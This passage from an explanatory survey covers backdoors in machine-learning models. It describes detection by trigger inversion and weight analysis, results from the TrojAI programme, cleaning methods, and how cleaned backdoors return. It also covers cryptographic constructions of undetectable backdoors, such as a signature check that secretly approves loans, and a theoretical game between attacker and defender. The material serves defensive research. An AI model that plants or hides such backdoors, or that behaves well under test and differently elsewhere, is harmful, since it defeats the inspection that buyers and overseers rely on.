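over a set of clean images. Here *f*(*x*′) is the model's prediction. The loss *L* is small when the model confidently chooses *t*, and ‖*m*‖₁ is the sum of the mask's values, or roughly the number of pixels that the patch covers. The constant λ sets the price of a larger patch.

Suppose λ is 0.01 and the model gives the target label a probability of 0.99 on every altered image, for a loss of about 0.01. A mask of size 15 brings the total to 0.16, and one of size 100 brings it to 1.01. Both patches work equally well, but the smaller one has the lower total, so it is the better solution if the search can find it. The search starts with an arbitrary mask and pattern and repeatedly adjusts them to lower the total, much as training adjusts a model's weights.

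The result is one mask size per label. Suppose a ten-class model gives sizes of 90, 95, 100, 105, 110, 100, 98, 102, 96 and 15. Neural Cleanse tests for an outlier as follows:

1. Find the median size, which is 99.
2. Find how far each size is from 99. The distances are 9, 4, 1, 6, 11, 1, 1, 3, 3 and 84, and their median is 3.5.
3. Multiply 3.5 by 1.4826, which gives about 5.2. For normally distributed data, this scaled value estimates the standard deviation, and one extreme size hardly affects it.
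4. Divide each distance by 5.2 and flag any label that scores above 2 and has an unusually small mask.

The last label scores 84/5.2, or about 16, so the method flags it as the target of a backdoor. The label with a mask of 110 scores 2.1, but the method ignores it because a large mask means the label is hard to reach.

The test measures how unusual a mask is for that model, not its absolute size. If the last mask had been 88 instead of 15, the median and the scaled deviation would have been the same, and the label would have scored 2.1. The method would have flagged it even though the next smallest mask was 90. The test can also miss real triggers. If the attacker had planted triggers for six of the ten labels and each produced a mask of about 15, the median would also be about 15, and none of the six would look unusually small.

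When the test works, the inspector learns which label the attacker chose and gets an approximate copy of the trigger, which is useful for cleaning the model. Reese and colleagues note that Neural Cleanse also included ways to remove the backdoor, by pruning neurons or by training the model to ignore the recovered pattern.

Abad and colleagues retested Neural Cleanse and two other detectors on sets of ten poisoned models. The detectors found BadNets backdoors in several types of network but missed those from Narcissus, a clean-label attack. The researchers conclude that good results on the usual tests, which mostly involve BadNets and simple datasets, do not show that a detector will work more widely.

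### Searching faster and for other kinds of trigger

Neural Cleanse runs a separate search for each label, which takes a long time when there are many labels. According to *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection*, the method needs more than eight days for a model with 250 classes. A trigger that works only on one source class takes even longer to find, because the inspector then has to search each ordered pair of classes, and ten classes form 90 such pairs.

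One of the TrojAI teams used a method called K-Arm to shorten scanning. It works briefly on one label, then chooses which to work on next, favouring labels whose masks are already small or shrinking quickly. The choice is partly random, so other labels can get another turn. In one poisoned model, the true target's mask was still larger than many others after five rounds, but it eventually stood out. Reese and colleagues report that K-Arm cut scanning time by 62–99% compared with Neural Cleanse and another early method.

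Searching for a small patch is also unsuited to triggers that change the whole image, as a photo filter does. *UNICORN*, another method from the programme, learns to transform pixels into another representation of the image, such as its frequencies, and searches for a compact trigger there. In tests against eight attacks, the triggers it recovered worked 95.60% of the time on average.

Text needs a different search because one word cannot change gradually into another. PICCOLO represents the unknown trigger word as a list of probabilities, one for every word in the vocabulary, and adjusts them until the model makes the chosen mistake. This rarely recovers the exact trigger, but it produces a shortlist of likely words. PICCOLO then tests whether the model is unusually sensitive to any of them. It achieved an AUC of about 0.9 on 3,839 text models, roughly half poisoned.

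For object detectors, the search has to cover the class under attack, the class the attacker wants and the box in which to place the patch. ODSCAN starts by trying to change every box for a few steps, then concentrates on the boxes whose confidence in the target class has grown most. It finished in a few hundred seconds, within TrojAI's ten-minute limit, while several older scanners would have taken an average of 50 hours.

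All these searches can also produce false alarms, because an unpoisoned model can have weaknesses that look like an attacker's work. Reese and colleagues call these weaknesses "natural" trojans.

### Weight analysis

Training a backdoor into a model changes its weights, and weight analysis looks for statistical traces of that change. The inspector does not have to search for a trigger or run the model, so the method needs no images or text, which helps when the data are private.

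The final layer of a classifier shows why there might be something to find. Just before this layer, the network has summarised the input as a list of numbers, **f**(*x*). The final layer holds a row of weights **w**ᵢ and a bias *b*ᵢ for each class *i*, and calculates that class's score as

*z*ᵢ = **w**ᵢ · **f**(*x*) + *b*ᵢ.

When the network is trained on a triggered image with the target label *t*, the update adds a multiple of (1 − *p*ₜ)**f**(*x*) to the target's row of weights, where *p*ₜ is the probability the model currently gives that label. In many common networks the numbers in **f**(*x*) cannot be negative, so each of these updates raises the target's weights or leaves them unchanged. Ordinary images of the target class have the same effect, but the poisoned model must also learn to give the target label to triggered images from every other class. The target's row therefore tends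 to end up with an unusually large sum.

A team at the University of California, San Diego, tested for this with Dixon's Q, which divides the gap between the two largest values by the range. Suppose nine classes have row sums between 1.0 and 1.8, and the tenth has 4.0. Then Q is (4.0 − 1.8)/(4.0 − 1.0), or 0.73. This exceeds the usual 5% cut-off for ten values, about 0.47, so the inspector would treat the tenth class as a possible target.

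The row sum alone is not a reliable sign of poisoning. *Lightweight and Fast Backdoor Model Detection* (2026) found that some attacks raised the target's bias instead of its weights, and others changed only the shape of the weight distribution. Its method, DFBScanner, therefore combines several measures of the final layer and compares them with the scores expected of clean models. In a test that included more than 5,000 poisoned image classifiers, it caught 97.17% of the poisoned models and wrongly flagged 0.95% of the clean ones. Each scan took about a millisecond on an ordinary processor.

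Most TrojAI teams examined the whole network and used another machine-learning model to identify which traces mattered. They started with models they knew were clean or poisoned. For each one, they calculated features such as the mean, spread and extreme values of the weights in every layer, then trained a classifier to separate the two groups. The simplest version used the individual weights as features and classified models with a logistic regression on the 1,000 most informative ones.

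Individual weights are hard to compare across networks because two networks can do the same calculation with their neurons in a different order, so weights at the same position may be unrelated. Sorting the weights in each layer by size removes the effect of neuron order. On models that started from random weights, sorting raised the AUC from 0.54 to 0.87 for digit classifiers and from 0.44 to 0.90 for traffic-sign classifiers.

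But sorting also discards each weight's position, which is useful information when models start from the same pretrained weights and their neurons still correspond. For one group of such models, sorting lowered the AUC from 0.98 to 0.81. Inspectors therefore do better if they know how the supplier trained the model.

### How TrojAI tested the methods

Researchers who test a detector on their own poisoned models can adjust it, even unintentionally, to suit those models. TrojAI, a programme that IARPA announced in 2019, was designed to prevent this. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) ran the tests in rounds, each with its own type of model. According to *Trojan Detection Evaluation* (Majurski, Juba and colleagues, 2020), teams submitted their detectors as packaged software, NIST ran them on models the teams had never seen, and the results went on a public leaderboard.

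In each detection round, NIST published a training set of models, with labels showing which were poisoned, and kept a test set on its own machines. In most rounds it also held back a third set to check whether teams had fitted their detectors too closely to the test set. The first round, in June 2020, had 1,000 image classifiers for training and 100 in each of the other sets. Over the whole programme NIST produced 19,264 models, about half of them poisoned. Reese and colleagues explain that NIST did not send the test models to the teams because people might then have solved cases by hand, and the aim was an automatic tool.

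The early image rounds used artificial traffic signs on photographs of streets. The triggers were coloured polygons or filters that changed the whole picture, and some worked only on one class, in one position or in one colour. NIST also put the trigger on images of other classes without changing their labels, so that the model would learn the intended switch from one class to another rather than just recognise the trigger.

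The table shows the best AUC that Reese and colleagues report for each method in selected rounds. A dash means their results tables for that method do not include the round.

| Models in the round | Weight analysis | Trigger inversion |
|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, June 2020 | – | 0.91 |
| Image classifiers, February 2021 | – | 0.93 |
| Image classifiers, September 2022 | 0.99 | 0.86 |
| Text sentiment, March 2021 | – | 0.95 |
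| Text sentiment, April 2021 | – | 0.94 |
| Several text tasks, January 2022 | 0.77 | 0.92 |
| Object detectors, August 2022 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
| Object detectors, February 2023 | 0.75 | 0.93 |
| PDF malware detectors, December 2022 | 0.99 | – |
| Android malware detectors, November 2023 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Network-attack detectors, February 2024 | 0.72 | 0.71 |

These are good results for detectors that had no example of the trigger. They support the main claim behind screening, that a backdoor can be found before anyone activates it. Trigger inversion was also fairly consistent, with a best AUC above 0.9 in most of these rounds.

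Weight analysis varied more, even within a round. On the image classifiers of September 2022, the logistic regression scored 0.99, while a method that summarised the weights as histograms scored 0.68. On object detectors, the best score for weight analysis fell from 0.96 in August 2022 to 0.75 in February 2023, and the logistic regression scored 0.56 in the later round. ODSCAN's developers plausibly attribute the drop to the later round's mix of several network designs and datasets. The earlier round had two designs and one dataset, so a classifier could learn what a normal model of that kind looks like.

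In the rounds above, the teams trained their weight-analysis classifiers on dozens or hundreds of models from the same source as the test models, each labelled as clean or poisoned. A buyer may have only one model, and would have to find or build a similar collection to train such a classifier. NIST later reduced the training sets, in some rounds to one clean model and one poisoned one, because it wanted detectors that could work with fewer examples.

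The test conditions favoured detectors in two other ways. Teams could submit a new version about every 12 hours and see its score, so they could gradually tune a detector to the hidden test set. NIST also required its models to be accurate and made them as resistant to adversarial inputs as it reasonably could, so that ordinary mistakes would not look like backdoors. A model from a public website may be less well made and may be harder for a detector to judge.

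A detector with a high AUC can also give the buyer unreliable probabilities. TrojAI at first ranked detectors by cross-entropy, which heavily penalises confident mistakes, but switched to AUC because many detectors ordered the models well despite giving poor probabilities. In the February 2024 round, the weight-analysis detector with an AUC of 0.72 had a cross-entropy of 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have scored by assigning 50% to every model. A buyer deciding whether to accept a particular model should therefore not assume that such a detector's probabilities are accurate.

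### What each method can miss

Reese and colleagues call trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the programme, especially as models grew. It gives the inspector a pattern to examine and test, whereas weight analysis gives only a probability that something is wrong. But the search relies on the trigger being consistent and small in some description of the input. It can fail when several triggers lead to the same label or when the trigger looks like ordinary data. It also often needs substantial computing power and careful tuning.

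Weight analysis is fast once someone has trained the classifier, but a classifier that works on one type of network may not work on another. Compressing a model can also change its weights in ways that resemble a backdoor or conceal one.

Large models are a particular problem for weight analysis. When a network is only just large enough for its task, most of its weights are needed, and a backdoor's changes tend to stand out. A large network with a simple task has many spare weights, so the backdoor can be spread thinly among them. In an experiment with one dataset and one type of trigger, detection accuracy fell as the models grew. The researchers warn against reading too much into this result, because larger models also produce more features, so the detection classifier needs more examples to learn from.

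One of the TrojAI teams suggests using weight analysis to pick out suspicious models quickly, then using trigger inversion to confirm that they are poisoned. This would save computing time, but it would miss any poisoned model that looked clean in the weight analysis, because nobody would search that model for a trigger.

### Cleaning the model

Once inspectors suspect a backdoor, they can reject the model or try to clean it. Some owners skip detection and clean every model they receive. But Reese and colleagues point out that cleaning always reduces accuracy somewhat, so an owner who cleans a sound model makes it less accurate for no benefit.

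Fine-pruning, from 2018, is one of the oldest cleaning methods. It assumes that the neurons behind a backdoor are mostly inactive on ordinary inputs, because their job is to respond to the trigger. The defender does the following:

1. Run clean images through the model and record how active each neuron is.
2. Remove the least active neurons, stopping before accuracy falls too far.
3. Train the remaining network briefly on clean data, to recover lost accuracy and weaken whatever is left of the backdoor.

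Guan and colleagues also tested fine-pruning against the seven CIFAR-10 attacks they had used to test their own method. On a ResNet, a widely used design for image networks, accuracy hardly changed, but the average attack success rate fell only from 88.18% to 66.09%. The results varied widely between attacks. Fine-pruning cut the success rate of WaNet, an image-warping attack, from 89.91% to 0.20%, but had practically no effect on a trigger blended over the whole picture, which still worked 94.14% of the time. On VGG, the average success rate fell only from 85.40% to 83.11%.

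This is likely because some backdoors use neurons that are also active on clean images, so removing the inactive ones leaves the backdoor intact. Adversarial neuron pruning, a later method, removes neurons based on their sensitivity instead of their activity. In the same test on the ResNet, it lowered the average attack success rate to 12.65%, but accuracy fell from 92.31% to 87.82%.

Selective amnesia (SEAM) is a more drastic method that does not require identifying the bad neurons. It relies on catastrophic forgetting, the tendency of a network to lose an old skill when it trains on something new. The defender first trains the model on clean images with random labels, so a cat might be labelled a truck. This makes the model forget the backdoor along with how to classify images. The defender then restores the original skill by training the model on a small set of clean images with the correct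 labels. These images do not contain the trigger, so they do not directly reteach the backdoor.

Reese and colleagues report that SEAM outperformed the leading defences of its time on image and text models. It needs only a few clean samples and no knowledge of the trigger, but the defender must have correctly labelled data and trust that the data contain no poisoned examples.

ETF-FT, from the San Diego team, is based on a regularity in well-trained classifiers. Late in training, the final layer's rows of weights tend to become equal in length, with the same angle between every pair. This arrangement, part of what researchers call neural collapse, is a simplex equiangular tight frame, the "ETF" in the method's name. For *K* classes, the cosine of the angle between any two rows is −1/(*K* − 1), so the rows are 120° apart for three classes and about 96° apart for ten.

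The team found that backdoors disturb this symmetry. ETF-FT replaces the final layer with a randomly generated symmetrical one, which stays fixed while the defender trains the rest of the network on a small set of clean data. This data need not come from the original training set. Replacing the final layer removes any extra weight it gave the attacker's target class, and fixing the new layer prevents training from restoring that weight there. The earlier layers may still detect the trigger, so the clean training must break the link between the trigger and the target class. According to Reese and colleagues, the method works on many types of network, including transformers.

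TrojAI tested cleaning in separate rounds near the end of the programme. Reese and colleagues conclude that completely removing a backdoor is still an unsolved problem. Cleaning can weaken it, but the defender cannot be certain that none of it remains.

Cleaning may also do more harm on difficult tasks than the usual tests suggest. When Abad and colleagues ran I-BAU, a widely used cleaning method, on ImageNet models, accuracy fell to nearly zero. They used each method's default settings and acknowledge that tuning might have improved the results. But a defender who has never seen the trigger cannot measure how often the attack succeeds, so they have little to guide the tuning.

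### Whether a removed backdoor can return

A low attack success rate after cleaning could mean that the backdoor is gone or only that it is dormant. Researchers have recently tried to distinguish these cases by training the cleaned models further.

In *Uncovering, Explaining, and Mitigating the Superficial Safety of Backdoor Defense*, Min, Qin and colleagues (2024) trained image classifiers that five leading methods had cleaned for five more passes over 1,000 images. A few of these images, less than 1% of the number poisoned in the original attack, carried the original trigger and the attacker's label. All the cleaned models quickly regained their backdoors. The attack success rate recovered to about 82% on average in models cleaned by adversarial neuron pruning, and to about 85% in those cleaned by FST, a fine-tuning method.

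Two comparisons make this more convincing. The researchers gave the same training to models that had never been poisoned, and the attack success rate stayed low, so a few examples were not enough to teach the backdoor from scratch. The rate also stayed low in models that they had first cleaned using the real trigger with correct labels. This cleaning is unrealistic, because the defender would need to know the trigger, but it shows that more lasting removal is possible.

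Min and colleagues explain the difference by examining models partway between the cleaned weights and the original poisoned ones. Ordinary cleaning moves the weights just far enough for the attack to stop working, and a little training in the wrong direction can move them back. Cleaning with the real trigger moves them much further away. The researchers used this finding to develop Path-Aware Minimization, which calculates its updates from an intermediate model instead of the cleaned one. These updates keep pushing the weights away from the backdoor after the attack success rate has fallen. Models cleaned this way kept a low attack success rate after the extra training.

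*Purifying Backdoored Large Vision-Language Models by Removing Hijacked Directions* (2026) reports a similar pattern in LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images. The researchers cleaned poisoned models and then trained them on between 10 and 500 poisoned samples. In models cleaned by fine-pruning, 50 samples were enough to restore a high attack success rate. The rate rose much more slowly in models cleaned with the researchers' own method, OrthoPurify, which removes the directions in the weights that the backdoor relies on. The comparison included an uncleaned model but not one that had never been poisoned, so it is less clear how much of the rise came from the old backdoor and how much from learning a new one.

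The extra training in both experiments included poisoned data, so the results matter most to owners who keep training a model on material that an attacker can influence, such as web pages. The results do not show that a backdoor comes back when the new data are clean.

Fine-tuning on clean data may not remove a backdoor. *PBP* (2024), which presents a cleaning method for malware detectors, found that models fine-tuned only on clean data often converged back to the backdoored behaviour. This happened with several fine-tuning methods, so its method first disrupts the suspect neurons.

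*Backdoor in the Loop* (2026) gives a more recent example with a retriever, the part of an AI search system that picks documents for the system to read. With the trigger in the question, the poisoned retriever reduced the system's score on one set of questions from 53.99 to 25.62. A large gap remained after the researchers trained the retriever on 27,500 clean samples, even when they first removed 30% of its weights. They then planted a second backdoor and trained the retriever to remove it, hoping this would also remove the first. The training removed the second backdoor completely but left the first in place. A defender who tests a cleaning method on a backdoor they planted themselves could therefore wrongly conclude that the method also removes an attacker's.

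An attacker may not even need to retrain the model. Min and colleagues also trained a small network to add faint changes to triggered images, so that a cleaned model would respond to them like the model that had been retrained and poisoned again. This reactivated backdoors in models that had seemed safe. At first, the changes also fooled models that had never had a backdoor, so they were working partly as ordinary adversarial inputs. The researchers added a penalty to discourage this, which makes the result better evidence of a surviving backdoor, though the two effects are still hard to tell apart.

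## The case that inspection can fail in principle, and defences that do without it

TrojAI's detectors worked because planting a backdoor usually leaves a trace, such as unusual weights or a small patch that works on many inputs. But *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that, under assumptions cryptographers widely accept, an attacker can plant a backdoor in some models without leaving any trace that a computer could find in a practical amount of time.

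A backdoor is undetectable if backdoored models are computationally indistinguishable from honestly trained ones. This means that when a coin toss decides which kind of model a tester receives, no efficient test can identify it noticeably more than half the time, which is the success rate of guessing. An efficient test's running time grows no faster than a polynomial in the size of the model, so a test with unlimited time might still succeed.

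This is a stronger claim than an experiment can support, because an experiment can only show that a backdoor escaped the detectors researchers tried. A proof covers every efficient detector, including those nobody has invented yet.

### A backdoor made from a digital signature

A digital signature scheme uses a secret key and a public key. The owner of the secret key can sign any message, and anyone with the public key can check whether a signature is valid. Without the secret key, nobody can feasibly produce a valid signature for a new message, even after seeing many signed ones.

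Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues imagine a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a classifier for loan applications. The company adds a signature check that runs alongside the classifier. The check treats one part of each application as a message and another part, such as the least significant digits of its numbers, as a possible signature. If the signature is valid, the check overrides the classifier and approves the loan. The company can then sell customers instructions on which digits to change.

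Ordinary applications have practically no chance of passing the signature check. If a signature is 256 bits long and each message has only one valid signature, a random string is valid with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 1 in 10⁷⁷. The bank will therefore measure the same accuracy as for the original classifier.

This construction works with any classifier. It requires only that one-way functions exist. These are easy to compute but hard to reverse, and most of cryptography already depends on them. Trigger inversion is unlikely to help because the signature depends on the rest of the input, so there is no single patch to find. Seeing some triggered inputs also does not help anyone create new ones.

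Trying to clean a poisoned model by training it further may also fail. The researchers prove that an attacker can rewrite any neural network, adding one layer, so that its outputs stay the same but gradient descent, the standard training method, no longer changes its weights.

However, the proof of undetectability applies only to black-box defenders, who can only send inputs and read the answers. Someone who opens the model file might notice the signature check, since the construction does not hide it. Comparing the model with a reference design could expose the check, as it could an architectural backdoor. Even then, the defender could not feasibly find an input that triggers the backdoor.

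### Hiding a backdoor from someone who has the weights

A white-box result applies to a defender who has the full model, as most people who download one do. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove such a result for networks trained with random Fourier features, a method that trains only the last layer of a small network. For an input *x*, the network outputs the sign of

Σᵢ *w*ᵢ cos(2π(**g**ᵢ · *x* + *b*ᵢ)).

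The vectors **g**ᵢ and the shifts *b*ᵢ are random and stay fixed, while training sets the weights *w*ᵢ.

The attacker runs the correct training program on the correct data and cheats only when drawing the random numbers. An honest trainer draws each **g**ᵢ from a normal distribution, while the attacker uses a distribution that looks the same but has a hidden regularity along a secret direction. Adding a secret vector **k** to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a cycle, which reverses its sign. If the terms of the sum were 0.24 and −0.10, the total would change from 0.14 to −0.14 and the label would flip.

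Telling the two distributions apart is as hard as certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers also rely on these problems for encryption meant to withstand quantum computers. If the problems are hard, no efficient test can find the backdoor, even with access to the weights, the training data and the random numbers. A similar construction for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units, which output zero for negative inputs, relies on the difficulty of sparse PCA, which means finding a faint pattern that involves only a few of many variables.

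| | Signature backdoor | Random-feature backdoor |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Any classifier | Networks with one hidden layer of random cosine or ReLU features |
| What the defender can see | Answers only | Weights, architecture and training data |
| Assumption | One-way functions exist | Lattice problems or sparse PCA are hard |
| Can others copy the trigger after seeing it? | No | Yes |

The last row describes a weakness of the random-feature backdoor. Anyone who sees an input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get **k**, then use it on any input. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) adds that repeated use could leave a pattern in a log of inputs, because the same offset would recur. A defender who monitors inputs could therefore, in principle, find evidence that someone inspecting the model could not.

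A buyer could also try to prevent the attack by demanding a cryptographic proof that the supplier trained the model correctly. But in this attack the supplier follows the training program, so the proof would also have to cover how the supplier drew the random numbers, or the buyer would have to provide them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues note that producing such a proof takes considerably more work than training the model.

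### Averaging over nearby inputs

Since inspection may fail, the same researchers propose a test-time defence. The defender makes several copies of each input, adds random noise to each, runs them through the model and uses the average or most common answer. STRIP also runs altered copies through the model, but uses the results to decide whether to flag the input.

Averaging works when the attacker's change is small compared with the noise. In the loan example, noise would usually spoil the signature, so most copies would get the classifier's ordinary decision.

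Alam and Saalmann (2026), in *Backdoors in ML*, a set of lecture notes from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, give a formula for the protection. Suppose the defender adds normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ, and a share *p* of the noisy copies, more than half, get the winning label. The combined answer is then the same for every input within a distance

*R* = σΦ⁻¹(*p*),

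where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. With σ = 0.5 and *p* = 0.9, the radius is 0.5 × 1.28, or 0.64. If only 60% of the copies agree, it shrinks to about 0.13. A trigger that moves a clean input by less than *R* cannot change the combined answer.

More noise can protect against larger changes, but it also blurs real differences between inputs. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues prove that the averaged model loses little accuracy if the true labels and the distribution of inputs are smooth enough, though the loss grows with the noise level σ. The protection does not depend on this smoothness, and the defender can measure the lost accuracy on clean data.

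An attacker who knows σ can use a trigger that makes a larger change. The researchers also note that error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a message despite some errors, could keep a signature readable through the noise. If a backdoor can survive a lot of noise, adding enough to stop it may make the model useless.

Averaging also fails if the attacker corrupts the model's answers throughout the area around an input. *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a tax office that buys a fraud detector from a supplier who has secretly designed it to approve every return from certain people. The detector would also approve slightly altered versions of those returns, so averaging would still give the wrong answer. These returns are so few that the detector's overall accuracy would hardly change.

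### A game with one model and one input

The proofs of undetectability concern a defender who has the model but has not seen a triggered input. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, ask how much it helps to have the input as well. They study a game played with a class of functions, such as all decision trees up to a certain size, that label each input 0 or 1:

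1. The attacker chooses a distribution of inputs and an original function *f* from the class.
2. Chance selects the trigger *x*\* from that distribution.
3. The attacker chooses a backdoored function *f*\* from the same class. It must give a different label from *f* at *x*\*, but may differ from *f* on at most a share ε of inputs.
4. The defender receives either *f* with a random input or *f*\* with the trigger, each with probability one half, and has to say which.

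The defender knows the full description of the function and can test it on random inputs. The backdoor changes the function's output on a random input with probability at most ε. A class of functions is defendable if the defender has a strategy that wins with high probability against every attacker.

A small example shows why the trigger must be random. Take the class of functions that output 1 on exactly one of 1,024 inputs and 0 on the rest, with all inputs equally likely. Suppose the attacker picks the function that outputs 1 on input 17, and chance then selects 600 as the trigger. The attacker has to change the output on 600 from 0 to 1, and only one function in the class outputs 1 there. The defender can therefore raise an alarm whenever the function outputs 1 on the input it is given. This fails only if the random harmless input or the trigger is 17, each of which has a probability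 of 1 in 1,024.

If the attacker sees the trigger before choosing the original function, they can pick an original that outputs 1 on 600 and a backdoored function that outputs 1 on some other random input, such as 17. Whichever function the defender receives, they see one randomly placed 1 and an unrelated random input, so they can only guess. An attacker who could choose the trigger would have the same advantage. Any two functions that differ at the trigger could swap roles, and the defender couldn't tell from the functions which was the original.

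#### The VC dimension theorem

If the defender has unlimited computing time, the outcome depends almost entirely on the class's Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension, the size of the largest set of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. The class in the example has a VC dimension of 1, because it can label any single input 0 or 1, but no function in it labels two inputs 1. A class containing every function on 1,024 inputs would have a VC dimension of 1,024.

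Christiano and colleagues prove that, for a class of VC dimension *d*, the defender's best guaranteed chance of winning is

max(½, 1 − Θ(*d*ε)),

where Θ(*d*ε) means *d*ε up to a constant factor. The chance therefore approaches 1 exactly when ε is o(1/*d*), which means that *d*ε shrinks towards zero. When *d*ε is large, the guarantee is no better than a coin toss.

A backdoor that affects fewer inputs is easier to catch. A function that changes its label on very few inputs has to be unusual for its class, and the defender can compare it with more normal functions. In a flexible class, an exception at one input is less unusual. If the class can label *d* equally likely inputs in any way, the attacker can start with random labels and flip only the one at the trigger. The result is another random labelling, so the defender has no clue that a label was flipped.

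In the winning strategy, the defender labels a random sample of inputs with the suspicious function, then uses a learning algorithm trained on that sample to predict the label of the input in question. The defender repeats this with fresh samples and raises an alarm if most predictions disagree with the label the function gives that input.

Each sample must be large enough for the algorithm to learn from, but small enough that it probably contains none of the inputs the attacker changed. The proof uses about *m* = 1/(5ε) inputs per sample. Suppose *d* is 10 and ε is one in a million, so *m* is about 200,000. The chance that a sample contains a changed input is then at most 20%, and a majority vote over many samples makes such samples very unlikely to decide the outcome. The learning algorithm's error rate is at most *d*/*m*, or 0.005%. With enough votes, the defender's total chance of losing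 in the proof is about 3*d*/*m*, or 0.015%.

#### Defenders with limited time

The learning algorithm in this proof takes exponential time, so the strategy is not practical for large models. Christiano and colleagues therefore also consider defenders who must work in polynomial time. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from examples, the defender can use it for the vote, which makes the class efficiently defendable.

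But some classes are not, and the researchers prove this for polynomial-size circuits, which can express any efficient calculation on inputs of fixed length. The proof assumes that one-way functions exist and that indistinguishability obfuscation is possible. This kind of obfuscation scrambles programs so that, if two programs behave the same way, nobody can efficiently tell their scrambled versions apart. An attacker can use it to hide a single changed output so well that an efficient defender can do hardly better than guess whether the change is there, even when given the input that triggers it.

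Decision trees are a more encouraging case. A tree applies a series of yes-or-no tests to the input until it reaches a leaf, which gives the label. If all inputs are equally likely, the defender only has to check how many tests the tree applied.

Suppose the trigger reaches a leaf after *a* questions in the original tree and *b* in the backdoored one. The two trees also give different labels to every other input with the same answers to those questions, and such inputs make up at least 2^−(*a*+*b*) of the total. If the backdoor's reach is 2⁻⁴⁰, or about one in a trillion, *a* + *b* must be at least 40, so at least one of the paths has 20 or more questions. In an original tree with 100 leaves, a random input has at most a 100/2²⁰ chance, or about 0.01%, of taking a path that long. The long path is almost certainly in the backdoored tree, so a defender who flags paths of 20 or more questions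 will rarely be wrong.

This check is much faster than learning a second tree because it uses the way the model reached its answer. Christiano and colleagues hope to find similar defences for other models, but have few examples so far.

These guarantees all assume a random trigger, which limits how far they apply. A real attacker usually picks a convenient trigger, such as a yellow square on a stop sign. The researchers were also interested in AI systems that might learn to behave well in training and badly elsewhere, and they acknowledge that nothing would make the trigger random in that case either.

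### Correcting an answer without looking for a backdoor

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues assume that the attacker can choose the input but not the task the model is supposed to learn. They show that a defender can sometimes remove a backdoor's effect without knowing whether the model contains one. They compare this to washing your hands, which removes germs you cannot see and does no harm if there are none.

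The idea comes from work in the 1980s on programs that correct their own errors. Suppose the true function *f* is linear, so that *f*(*x* + *r*) = *f*(*x*) + *f*(*r*). Then

*f*(*x*) = *f*(*x* + *r*) − *f*(*r*)

for any *r*. The defender can pick *r* at random and ask the model about *x* + *r* and *r* instead of *x*.

For example, let the true function be *f*(*x*) = 7*x* in arithmetic modulo 101, where numbers wrap around after 100. The correct answer for *x* = 5 is 35, but a backdoor makes the model answer 0. If the defender draws *r* = 40 and queries the model on *x* + *r* = 45 and on *r*, the model correctly answers 12 and 78. The difference is 12 − 78 = −66, which equals 35 modulo 101.

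The attacker cannot aim errors at these questions, because *x* + *r* and *r* are each equally likely to be any of the 101 numbers, whatever *x* is. If the model is wrong on five of the 101 inputs, the chance that at least one of the two answers is wrong is at most 10/101, or just under 10%. Running the procedure three times and taking the majority answer reduces the chance of error to less than 3%, and more runs reduce it further.

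The method makes two main assumptions. The model must be accurate on average, which the defender can check with a few labelled examples. The true function must also be linear or close to it, and the defender generally has to know or assume this. The defender does not need to see the weights or assume anything about how the attacker built the model.

Ordinary numbers do not wrap around, so *x* + *r* may fall outside the range of valid inputs. Even when it stays inside, its distribution depends on *x*, which lets an attacker place errors where the defender is likely to query the model. Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues solve this by choosing two random points on a straight line through *x* so that each point, taken alone, is equally likely to be anywhere in the valid range. The defender draws a line through the model's answers at these two points, reads off the value at *x*, repeats this many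 times and takes the median.

Small errors grow in this process because the two points tend to be far from *x*. For inputs with *n* numbers, the basic theorem guarantees an answer within δ only if the model is usually accurate to within δ/(20*n*). With 100 numbers per input, the model must be 2,000 times more accurate than the guaranteed answer. The theorem also assumes that inputs are spread uniformly over a bounded, convex region. However, the number of questions does not grow with *n*, and the correction itself needs no new training data.

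The method extends to polynomials of degree *k* by using *k* + 1 points on the line, but errors then grow much faster, by a factor that can reach the order of (*nk*²)^*k*.

The researchers also show how to produce a whole clean model for some yes-or-no functions, including shallow decision trees. Such a function is a sum of a limited number of large terms. The defender uses the suspicious model only to identify the large terms, then estimates their sizes from clean data. The attacker can't affect the result much, because any sufficiently accurate model has the same large terms.

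In each case, the defence guarantees that the output will be nearly the same whether or not the supplied model had a backdoor. This guarantee depends on the structure of the task. The researchers show that for a function with no structure, a defender who can only query the model may do no better than if they trained a new one.

### Where correction and detection come apart

"Without detection" here means without first deciding whether the model is poisoned. In the example above, comparing the corrected answer of 35 with the model's 0 would also show that the model was wrong on that input.

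*A Cryptographic Perspective on Mitigation vs. Detection in Machine Learning* (Gluch and Goldwasser, 2025) compares two kinds of defence against inputs designed to fool a model at test time. As the paper defines them, a defence by detection must flag any input on which the model is wrong, while a defence by mitigation may either flag the input or replace the model's answer with a correct one. Both must leave nearly all ordinary inputs unflagged.

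For classification, detection and mitigation can each be turned into the other. A defender with a detector has a form of mitigation, since they can keep the model's answer whenever the detector raises no alarm. A defender with a mitigation method can run it and flag the input if the new answer differs from the model's. Each input has only one correct label, so at least one of two different answers must be wrong.

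This second step fails for models that generate text or other content, because a request can have many correct answers. Two good translations of a sentence may differ, so a difference does not show that either is wrong. Gluch and Goldwasser prove that, given three standard types of cryptographic tool, mitigation is possible but detection is not for at least one generative task.

The task has inputs of increasing difficulty, and a correct answer to one input is itself a harder input. A model trained on *K* samples can handle inputs up to about level *K*. An attacker can feed the model's answers back into it until one is too hard for it. Half of the task's inputs are encrypted, so the attacker can disguise the hard input as an ordinary one. The defender cannot detect it, but can collect on the order of √*K* fresh samples and use them to build a slightly stronger model that answers correctly.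 If *K* is 10,000, √*K* is only 100.

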